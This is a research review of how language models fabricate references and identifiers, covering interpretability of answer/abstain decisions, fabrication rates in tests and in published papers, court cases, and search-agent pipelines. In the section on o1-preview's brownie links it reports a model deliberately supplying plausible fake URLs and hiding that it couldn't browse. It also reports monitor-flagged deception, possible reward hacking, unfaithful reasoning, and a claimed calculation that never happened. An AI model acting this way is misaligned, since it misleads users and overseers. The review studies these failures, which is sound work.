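Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) looks at how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a question. The researchers traced features, which are patterns of internal activity that they can match to a concept, and found that the model declines by default. A circuit (a group of connected features) pushes it to reply that it doesn't have enough information. Features for known entities suppress that circuit when the question is about someone famous. The model therefore answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it stated that Batkin plays chess.

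The same thing can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but knows little else about the person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and the model declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough.

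Identifiers seem especially vulnerable to this mistake. A request for a famous paper's DOI includes a title and authors that the model recognises, and that recognition could switch off the default refusal even if the model hasn't memorised the digits. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments didn't include DOIs. The researchers also needed quite strong interventions to produce these effects, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism.

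Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the decision in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the model writes its first token, they compare its scores for two kinds of opening:

margin = score of the best token that starts an answer − score of the best token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUC 0.81), but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, in which the model has information that it should abstain but answers anyway.

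They traced the margin to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. The components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and the ones that favour abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. Boosting the first group tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but even after a thousandfold boost to the second group, the models still answered some unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read these components correctly decided whether to answer or abstain 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin did. So the models contained usable information that didn't reach their output.

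This doesn't fully match Anthropic's account, in which refusal comes first and recognition overrides it. The two groups studied different models with different methods, and the order may vary.

A bigger obstacle to applying the commit-abstain result to identifiers is that the test questions either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the information needed. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly leave out wrong answers to answerable questions, and a request for a real paper's DOI is an answerable question. A model that can recognize when a question has no answer may still fail to recognize when an answer exists but it has never seen it, which is the situation behind the seen-once bound. The result is more relevant when a user asks for a source that doesn't exist.

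### Asking the model

Users can question a model even though they can't read its hidden states. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested two kinds of question. The direct question asks whether a paper with a given title exists. They asked the model this ten times and calculated the share of yes answers. The indirect question asks who wrote the paper. They asked this in three separate sessions, then had the same model rate how much the author lists overlapped.

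The indirect method is based on police interviews in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their answers. A model that has seen a paper many times in training should give the same authors each time it is asked, while one that is guessing should give different authors. For a supposed survey of communication complexity, the model answered that the paper existed, but its author lists had no name in common.

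Agrawal and colleagues had each of six models write 1,000 titles on computer-science topics and treated a title as invented if an exact search on Bing found nothing. By this test, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles. Its answers to later questions separated the invented titles from the real ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.878 for the question about authors and 0.887 for the best direct question. Combining the two kinds of question worked better still. Asking about authors worked better than asking directly with ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, but neither method was much use with the smallest Llama 2 model.

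Consistent answers can be wrong. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also flag a real paper as invented if the model can reproduce the title but not the authors. That problem looks more serious now than in 2023, because even recent models often invent coauthors for papers they otherwise identify correctly. Comparing only first authors might avoid some false alarms.

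Agrawal and colleagues say that the model "knows" in this sense (the quotation marks are theirs), and conclude that at least part of the problem lies in how models generate text rather than in what they have learned. That seems fair, but it's a strange sort of knowledge, because it shows up only when somebody collects several answers and finds that they disagree.

The same method should work for identifiers, although this experiment covered only titles. A model with its probability spread over a thousand possible DOIs will rarely give the same one three times. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a co-author of this experiment. Repeating the question wouldn't catch a DOI that the model firmly associates with the wrong paper, because the model would give the same wrong DOI every time.

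Asking for a confidence level is cheaper but less reliable. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey of ways to choose between models, describes experiments in which a model stated its confidence either along with the answer or in a follow-up. In both cases the stated confidence matched correctness poorly. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes a way to avoid relying on the number that a model writes. The model first answers a question and then has to judge its answer as true or false. Its confidence is

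P(True | question, answer)

which researchers compute from the model's scores for "True" and "False" as the next token. Someone using an ordinary chat window doesn't see those scores.

A few models now express doubt without being asked. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the prompts, giving the same reason as Claude Opus 4.8. But the refusals by Opus 4.8 don't seem to single out the references it would have invented. If it could tell which those were, the references it did supply should have been unusually reliable. Yet it fabricated a larger share (21.3%) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.0%), which hardly ever declined. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but it fits a model that has become more cautious about references in general better than one that can identify its own inventions.

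### The brownie recipes

The best-known evidence of intent comes from OpenAI's 2024 system card (a published report on a model's tests and risks) for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. After a long conversation about brownie recipes, the user asked for more references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should give "actual or plausible links", then that it couldn't retrieve URLs and so "should format plausible ones". Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's Strawberry "Thought Process" Sometimes Shows It Scheming to Trick Users* that the answer contained fake links with summaries and didn't mention that the model couldn't open web pages. One link supposedly led to an "ultimate fudgy brownies" recipe on Sally's Baking Addiction, a real website.

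OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.8% of o1-preview's responses as deceptive. About 0.38% of all responses contained a hallucination that appeared intentional, because the model's reasoning showed some awareness that the answer was wrong. This happened mainly when users asked for articles, websites or books that the model couldn't check without internet access. OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor caught no deception for any purpose other than satisfying the user's request.

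But fake links don't satisfy a request for references, and o1-preview had the information to know that. When asked whether people who want references expect plausible-looking URLs or valid ones, it replied that they generally expect valid ones. On this reading, the model either skipped an obvious check or acted against its own understanding of what the user wanted.

Training could have produced that behaviour. If another AI model scored o1's answers during reinforcement learning and couldn't open links or see o1's reasoning, convincing fake links would have earned the same reward as real ones. This is conjecture, because OpenAI hasn't published those training details. If it is right, o1 should behave similarly wherever a grader can't distinguish a good-looking answer from a correct one, for example in mathematical proofs. A pair of conversations in which o1 "proved" both a statement and its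 opposite weakly supports this.

The main reply is that a model may know a URL even if it can't retrieve it. Models remember many URLs, so o1-preview could have written one from memory, believing it was right. GPT-4o, a related model, treated the Sally's Baking Addiction link as real when questioned about it. "Plausible" can also mean "reasonable". A person might suggest the likely address of a Wikipedia article without having opened it, and that wouldn't be a lie.

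The wording of the reasoning counts against this reply to some extent. The phrase "actual or plausible" treats the two as alternatives, and o1-preview gave its inability to retrieve URLs as the reason for choosing plausible ones. That suggests it would provide links that might not exist, but doesn't show that it had identified any particular link as false. The failure to disclose is much easier to establish, because the model wrote down a limitation that mattered to the user and then left it out of the answer.

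An invented identifier may also be something between an honest mistake and a lie. Anthropic uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitting" for giving an answer without caring whether it's true. When the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one inside the model. The brownie links fit Frankfurt's term fairly well, since it only requires that the model produced them in a way that didn't depend on whether they were real, not that it believed they were false.

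### How far to trust the visible reasoning

The whole argument about brownies relies on the written reasoning as evidence of what the model was doing. OpenAI warned in the system card that such reasoning might not be fully legible or faithful. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) reviews later experiments that justify the warning, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often failed to mention hints that had influenced their answers. Reasoning that shows no plan to fabricate is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't fabricate.

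Mobini and colleagues tested whether cautious reasoning goes with better references. Between July and September 2026, they gave GPT-5.5 the details of 1,000 papers and asked it for 20 relevant references for each, without search and at both low and high reasoning effort. They scored the summaries of the model's reasoning from 1 to 5 for how much uncertainty they expressed and how much checking they described.

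With more effort, the share of references that matched a real record rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, and the summaries became longer and more cautious. But at a given level of effort, lists whose summaries were more cautious or described more checking were no more accurate. GPT-5.5 had no search tool, so it could only have checked references against its own memory.

Caution might still help in ways this comparison can't detect. Mobini and colleagues point out that a difficult paper may lead to both more caution and more errors, which would hide any benefit. They also scored each summary as a whole, so a well-founded doubt about one reference would be lost among the other 19. And they had only summaries, not the full reasoning, where another study they cite found that uncertain wording was linked to wrong answers.

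A better test of intent would follow individual identifiers. Researchers could ask a model for the same DOI many times to see whether its answer is stable, then compare the results with what the model writes in its reasoning and what it tells the user. If a model kept giving DOIs that it had marked as invented in its reasoning, and did so less often when it expected the user to click on them, its behavior would be hard to describe without referring to intent. None of these studies made that comparison.

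## How often are references fabricated in tests without search, and in published work?

In tests without web search, 8% to 95% of the references that models write are to works that don't exist. Audits of published papers usually find that well under 2% of references are invented. The rate is lower in audits because authors, reviewers and editors catch some invented references before publication, and because audits also include millions of references that no model had any part in.

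### The early ChatGPT tests

The best-known fabrication rates are 55% of citations for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4, but both figures are now out of date. They come from *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), for which Walters and Wilder had each model write 42 short papers of the kind that first-year college students hand in. They then searched for all 636 works cited. Both models were working from memory, because ChatGPT didn't normally search the web in April 2023, when the test was run.

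Walters and Wilder used a fairly generous standard, accepting a work as real if its title and authors came close to those of an actual publication and treating a wrong journal or year as an ordinary error. Even so, GPT-4 invented 70% of the book chapters it cited, compared with 8% of the books. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rarely gave links, so the study's two famous percentages measure invented works and hardly cover invented identifiers. One of the GPT-3.5 papers included a note that its bibliography entries were samples, not actual sources.

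Recently published results can come from older models. Ettien, Downing and colleagues reported in October 2026, in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, that 81% of the distinct citations they got from ChatGPT matched no source. But they ran the test in August and September 2024, and the participating librarians used a mix of versions, which some of them didn't record.

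### Thirteen models from 2025

The largest test, in *GhostCite*, covered 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. The researchers requested 375,440 references across 40 fields of computer science and got 331,809 that their software could read. Of those, 50.3% matched no real title. The rates for individual models ranged from 14.2% to 94.9%.

The researchers turned on a setting for web search and step-by-step reasoning in half of the runs. The headline rates combine both halves, so they don't reflect memory alone. The table shows the runs without search separately.

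| Model | Released | Invalid without search (%) | Invalid in all runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.8 | 23.5 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | September 2025 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 42.5 | 50.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
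| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | June 2025 | 75.8 | 71.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | April 2025 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 95.3 | 94.9 |

The search setting made almost no difference for most models, and GPT-5 did much worse with it on. The setting went through a third-party service and may not have activated each company's own search tool, so the comparison isn't a fair test of search.

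To decide whether a reference was real, a program searched for its title in DBLP (an index of computer science), Google Scholar and then the open web. It counted the single-character changes needed to turn the title into the closest match, and converted the count to a similarity score between 0 and 1. References scoring above 0.9 counted as valid, so a long title could differ by a word or two. Only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower. The researchers also checked 400 "valid" and 400 "invalid" references by hand, and found that the program had misclassified none of the first group and eight of the second.

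This method doesn't check authors, years or identifiers. A reference with a real title, invented coauthors and another paper's DOI passes, so the rates in the table cover only invented papers, not mismatched identifiers.

As in Niimi's experiment, the prompt probably raised the rates, because it required an exact number of references. It also did not allow apologies or empty lists.

The 13 models also did poorly at checking references from published papers. Given 100 entries, half of them invalid, they classified 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

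### Why the rates differ so much

The fabrication rate depends on the research field almost as much as on the model. *GhostCite* found an average rate of 29% for research on language processing and 80% for research on digital libraries. DeepSeek invented 2.6% of its references in computer vision and 52.5% in the catch-all category for other computer science. Such differences would be expected if models mainly memorize papers that appear often in their training text.

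In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect within a single discipline. In June 2025, they had GPT-4o write six literature reviews about three mental disorders. It invented 6% of the references on major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. For binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in a general overview and 46% in a review of digital treatments.

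Overall, 35 of 176 references (19.9%) were fabricated. The experiment was small, with one essay for each combination of disorder and review type, and references in the same essay probably aren't independent. Linardon and colleagues also don't report switching search off, and by June 2025 ChatGPT could search without being asked. Their table lists 35 fabricated references and 64 real ones with errors, which is 56% of the total and doesn't match their conclusion that nearly two-thirds were fabricated or inaccurate.

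Seifi and Seyfi (2026) tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 with search switched off in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*. On March 10, 2026, they asked each model for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. They told the models to rely on training data and not to fabricate anything. Of the 300 references, 165 (55.0%) had at least one error and 85 (28.3%) cited papers that don't exist. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 invented 27% and Grok-4 invented 50%.

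Again, the models did better on topics with famous studies. They invented 6.7% of the references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage, where there have been very large trials, and 50% on combined brain monitoring, where there have been none. Oddly, Grok-4 gave ten flawless references on one topic but had errors in at least nine out of ten on four others. Seifi and Seyfi attribute this to random variation, but Grok-4 could also have had access to more than its memory in that session. They ran each topic only once, so there is no way to tell.

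Seifi and Seyfi asked for papers from 2020 or later, which makes the task harder. In *GhostCite*, the share of invalid references rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. A model has seen little or nothing about papers published around the end of its training, but it can still generate references with those dates.

The evidence is mixed on whether asking for more references lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as lists grew from 5 to 15, while *GhostCite* found no consistent difference between 10, 20 and 30. Both could be right if a model runs out of papers it can cite accurately from memory after the first few entries.

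How users ask for sources can matter even more than how many they ask for. In December 2025, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues asked three chatbots 20 questions about rosacea, a skin disease, with search off (*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2026). They then asked each chatbot for full citations of the external references it had used. The chatbots hadn't looked anything up, so the accurate answer was that there were none.

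Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave references every time, but on their worst questions, 50.0% of ChatGPT's and 58.3% of DeepSeek's were to papers that don't exist. The same Claude model hardly ever declined when Topaz and colleagues asked it to supply a reference missing from a passage, so a model that often declines to give references in one test may still invent a paper when asked to find one.

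The rate also depends on what researchers count as a hallucination and whether they count repeats. When people ask a model the same thing several times, it tends to repeat real papers but invent new fake ones. In the test by Ettien and colleagues, Microsoft's Copilot had a rate of 42% when they counted every citation and 73% when they counted each distinct citation once. *GhostCite* counts every citation. Its 14% rate for DeepSeek would be roughly 23% if it counted each distinct citation once, judging by how often DeepSeek's titles recurred.

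The best guide to more recent models is the experiment by Mobini and colleagues, in which 15% to 22% of GPT-5.5's references matched no real record in the summer of 2026. That is close to GPT-4's 18% in 2023, but it doesn't show that models failed to improve, because the tasks differed. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five sources on broad topics, while Mobini and colleagues asked for 20 references relevant to one particular paper.

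### The identifiers on invented papers

Two of these tests covered the identifiers that models attach to papers they have made up. In the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, 33 invented references had a DOI. Of those DOIs, 21 opened an unrelated article, so a program that only checked whether links opened would have passed them. The other 12 didn't work. More than a third of the DOIs that GPT-4o gave for real papers were also wrong.

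Of the 85 invented references that Seifi and Seyfi found, 46 had no identifier, 36 had a wrong or broken one, and 3 had one that the researchers coded as correct. A correct identifier had to open a publication with the cited title and authors, which is impossible for a paper that doesn't exist, so these three presumably opened a very similar publication.

Seifi and Seyfi suggest that a missing identifier is a sign of doubt, because 54% of the invented references had none, compared with 26% of the others. The gap is smaller within a single model, because the pooled figures include DeepSeek, which rarely invented papers and nearly always gave identifiers, and so lowers the second figure. GPT-5.3 left out the identifier for 59% of its invented references and about 36% of the rest, and Grok-4 did so for 60% and 48%. Rejecting every Grok-4 reference without an identifier would therefore mean rejecting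 nearly half of the real papers.

### Counting the excess

In published papers, some real references match no database, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* counts only the increase in unmatched references since 2023 as fabrication. The researchers used a regression, but the basic idea is a subtraction:

estimated fabrications = number of references × (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before 2023)

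They applied it to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers, mainly in the social sciences and law) and PubMed Central (full-text biomedical articles). Their software first searched for each title in two large catalogues, which left 4.9% unmatched. Removing items that weren't academic references and repairing badly extracted titles lowered this to 1.5%, and a search of Google Scholar reduced it further. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024.

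| Archive | Estimated fabrications, August 2025 (% of references) | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27 | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025. They call this conservative, but their data stopped in August, so the last four months are a projection. Nearly two-thirds of the August total also comes from PubMed Central, where they examined one paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result.

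The method probably misses many fabrications. It checks only titles, so a real title with a wrong identifier passes. It also accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing a work with that title. Google Scholar lists even works found only in other papers' reference lists, and invented papers increasingly appear there this way. The audit therefore counts a fabricated reference as real once enough authors have copied it.

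The check could also show a false increase in fabrication in 2025, because papers from that year cite other very recent papers that catalogues may not have added yet. The Google Scholar search should find most of these, though perhaps not all.

Fabricated references are spread across many papers, with only a few in each. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. So the typical case is probably an author who accepted a model's suggestions and missed a bad one, rather than one who generated a whole paper.

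Maxim Topaz of Columbia University told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot he had used to polish a commentary added a reference to a paper that didn't exist. He had checked all the references, but a journal editor still queried that one. The experience led him to organise his own audit.

### Two audits of one archive

Topaz's audit, published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covers 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central. According to CIDRAP, it found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The widely quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about 4 to 56.9, while the share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

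The two audits give very different figures for PubMed Central. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates about twice as many fabricated references there in one month as Topaz's team found in just over three years. In late 2025, their rates per reference differ roughly twentyfold, which sample size can't explain.

The main cause is probably the approach. Topaz's team had to be confident about each reference. Their software fetched the record for the identifier given in a reference and compared it with the reference, then put suspicious cases through several filters and searched four databases. The filters were necessary because even a tiny error rate would produce many false alarms among 97.1 million references. When reviewers checked a sample of the flagged references, 91% were in fact fabricated. This check measures precision (how many of the flagged references are fake) but not recall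 (how many of the fakes the system finds), as the letter acknowledges in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*.

The audit could have missed a large share of invented references. It started with about 126 million references and verified 97.1 million, apparently those with an identifier to look up. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, more than half of the invented references had no identifier, so an audit that starts from identifiers would not examine them.

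The subtraction method, by contrast, can overcount. It can detect every kind of fabrication, but it also counts references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. The real figure for PubMed Central is therefore probably between the two audits' estimates, though neither shows where.

### Leading computer science conferences

*GhostCite* also includes an audit, with much more human checking. A title-matching program checked 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight conferences on AI and computer security, and flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants then spent about a month looking for the flagged references. More than half were valid, and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid and appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of all the papers. Most were untraceable, and the rest were real works with badly wrong details.

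Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had an invalid reference, and the rate hardly changed when ChatGPT came out. In 2025 it jumped to 1.61%. If the earlier rate is a baseline for ordinary human error, a little under half of the affected papers in 2025 are above that baseline.

Some human errors are easy to mistake for AI errors. Sixteen papers cite AugMix, a well-known method for training image classifiers, under a title it never had. The researchers traced the wrong title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. A reference in a NeurIPS 2025 paper looks much more like a model's work. It credits "Alex Brown and James Wilson" with an article in the "Journal of Software Engineering" that nobody could find.

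The researchers also surveyed academics about their habits and received 94 usable responses. About 41% admitted copying ready-made references without checking them. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 77% said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Of those who use AI tools, 41% said they come across invented citations often or very often. The sample was small and partly recruited through social media, but the answers help explain how a reference that takes a minute to disprove can get through peer review.

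### What a published reference can't reveal

None of these audits can identify the tool behind a fabricated reference. A reference list doesn't record which model wrote an entry or whether it had search, and a person could have invented it without a model. Topaz told 林 that his audit showed that the problem exists but didn't determine its cause. He thinks paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, account for some of the rise.

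There is decent circumstantial evidence that language models are the main cause. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found that fabricated references were more common in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. But this evidence doesn't distinguish one AI product from another.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the steepest rise in fabricated references began around the middle of 2024. Topaz's team attribute the gap to publishing delays, since a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Delays can't fully explain it, because the rise was also late on arXiv, where papers appear within days. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that the cause may be newer assistants that search the web and assemble citations automatically, and *GhostCite* makes a similar guess about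 AI agents in 2025. If so, some fabricated references in print came from models that did have search, but neither audit has direct evidence of this.

Published rates also can't be converted into error rates for models, because nobody knows how many references models suggested or how many bad ones authors deleted before submitting. Because of publishing delays, a journal article from early 2026 mostly reflects the models of 2025.

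### Invented cases in court

Court filings are a partial exception, because judges can order lawyers to explain where a citation came from. In 2023, the plaintiff's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief in a federal court in New York that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly decided by the Eleventh Circuit, with the citation 925 F.3d 1339 and the docket number 18-13694.

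*Varghese* didn't exist, but both of its identifiers belong to real cases. Page 1339 of volume 925 is in the middle of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision by a different court, and the docket number belongs to an unrelated case against the U.S. Attorney General. Such mismatched identifiers are to be expected when the numbering is so dense. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, in large part because they had stood by the cases after the court began asking questions.

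Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries by the end of 2025 and was growing quickly. The count is a lower bound on the number of such filings, because the database includes a case only if someone noticed the problem and the court wrote about it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* cites an April 2026 *New York Times* report on Sullivan & Cromwell, a large law firm that had attributed errors in a court filing to AI hallucinations.

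Government reports have had the same problem. In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that at least seven studies cited in the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health didn't exist. The White House blamed formatting. Some of the report's web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in citations, a rare clue to which tool was used. That suggests someone used ChatGPT for at least some of the references, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the seven studies.

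### Consequences for authors

When Topaz's team did their audit, 98.4% of the journal articles with fabricated references had been neither corrected nor retracted.

Journals are stricter with papers they haven't published yet. Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that the journal rejects papers with hallucinated citations, even if it has already started accepting them. It may also contact an institution where the problem seems common and recommend better training. Kleinert conceded that existing tools can't always detect the most realistic fabricated citations.

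The archives' filters catch only a minority of fabricated references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and found a fabrication rate 4.5 times as high as in accepted ones. But moderators don't check reference lists systematically, and an estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references got through. Journals did no better. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their unmatched references remained in the published version.

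In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to produce. Targeting review articles makes sense, since in Topaz's audit they had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles, partly because their reference lists are longer. But judging by the bioRxiv figures, peer review will probably remove few of the fabricated references from the review articles that arXiv still accepts.

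## How does web search change what goes wrong?

With web search, a model can copy an identifier from a page instead of reconstructing it, so fabricated identifiers should become much rarer. Measurements mostly show this, especially for models from 2026. But the identifier can still be corrupted at any of several steps between the search result and the final answer, and a model that copies it correctly can still attach it to a claim the source doesn't support.

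### From the query to the final report

A model with a search tool can still answer entirely from memory, including any identifiers it gives. A deep-research agent asked for a report on vaccines, for example, might supply a PMID for every study without searching. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same 1,000 prompts and let each decide when to search. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) also found that agents tended to stop using their tools on the hardest biomedical questions.

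If the agent does search, it writes a query and gets back a list of pages, usually each with a title, a URL and a short extract. In real ChatGPT conversations, Amani and colleagues counted an average of about 43 URLs per user prompt. The right article may be in the list without its PMID, because the URL leads to the publisher's site rather than PubMed. The agent then has to look up the PMID or write it from memory.

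An agent may also fail to open a page it has found. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HALLUHARD* that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open directly from the links they found. Such an agent has a real title and a real URL, but only the extract in the search results as evidence of the paper's findings.

An agent that reads many pages usually takes notes. Its software may also delete the oldest text, or replace it with a summary, when the run gets too long for the model. Either step can keep the finding but drop the identifier. "A large trial found 91% efficacy" is a reasonable note, but it omits the eight-digit identifier that the model will need later.

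In one of Jeong's examples, an agent named the right vaccine trial and reported an efficacy of about 91%, which was roughly correct, but the PMID it gave belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. It looks as if the agent lost the original PMID and reconstructed it, although Jeong doesn't say at which step the mistake happened.

Many deep-research systems divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the hand-offs between them to a game of telephone, where a message changes as it is passed along. The paper examines three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each one, a searcher condenses the pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

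The researchers sampled sentences from each agent's output on 20 research tasks and had another model compare each sentence with the input that agent had received. A sentence counted as a mistake if the input didn't support it or if it lacked supporting citations. For extracts copied word for word, the only possible mistake was missing context. The model's verdict matched the human one for 76% of 50 test sentences.

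| Agent | AI-Q: mistakes (%) | MS-Agent: mistakes (%) | TrajectoryKit: mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied extracts | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

The agents summarized single documents fairly well, but AI-Q's searcher did much worse because it summarized all the documents from a query together. The orchestrators of AI-Q and MS-Agent made mostly citation errors. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the internal number of a reporter's note, which means nothing outside the system, instead of a source. TrajectoryKit, which runs a small model at every step, made mostly invention errors, often attributing a precise made-up statistic to a source that doesn't contain it.

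Hirsch and colleagues removed any URL that wasn't in a system's search log before they scored the final reports, so their study doesn't measure how often agents write identifiers from memory. It does show that claims often lose their citations before they reach the final report, and an agent would then have to reconstruct them. When they gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes in a follow-up test, the share of claims with adequate support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors were about four points, so some of that gain could be chance.

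At the last step, the model can type the identifier token by token, or it can write a short marker that ordinary software replaces with the stored URL. The second method prevents typing errors, but the model can still choose the marker for the wrong source.

### Fabricated URLs in the systems of 2025

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published a study of URLs from ten systems with web search. They took existing answers to 100 research questions, extracted the URLs from the text and tried to open them. They didn't count pages that blocked automated visitors as dead. They used the Wayback Machine to sort the dead URLs into fabricated and stale ones.

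| System | URLs | Dead (%) | Judged fabricated (%) | Stale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
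| GPT-4o mini, search preview | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, search preview | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 |

The paper gives a total of 53,090 URLs for this test, but the ten systems in the table account for only 23,269. The larger number presumably includes some of the 13 other systems in the same dataset, which Rao and colleagues left out because their data were missing or looked anomalous.

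In the pooled results, 10.7% of the URLs from the two deep-research agents looked fabricated, compared with 4.8% from the eight search-augmented models. The study concludes that deep-research agents fabricate more, but the agents' pooled rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 73% of their URLs. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than every search-augmented model except the two Claude models.

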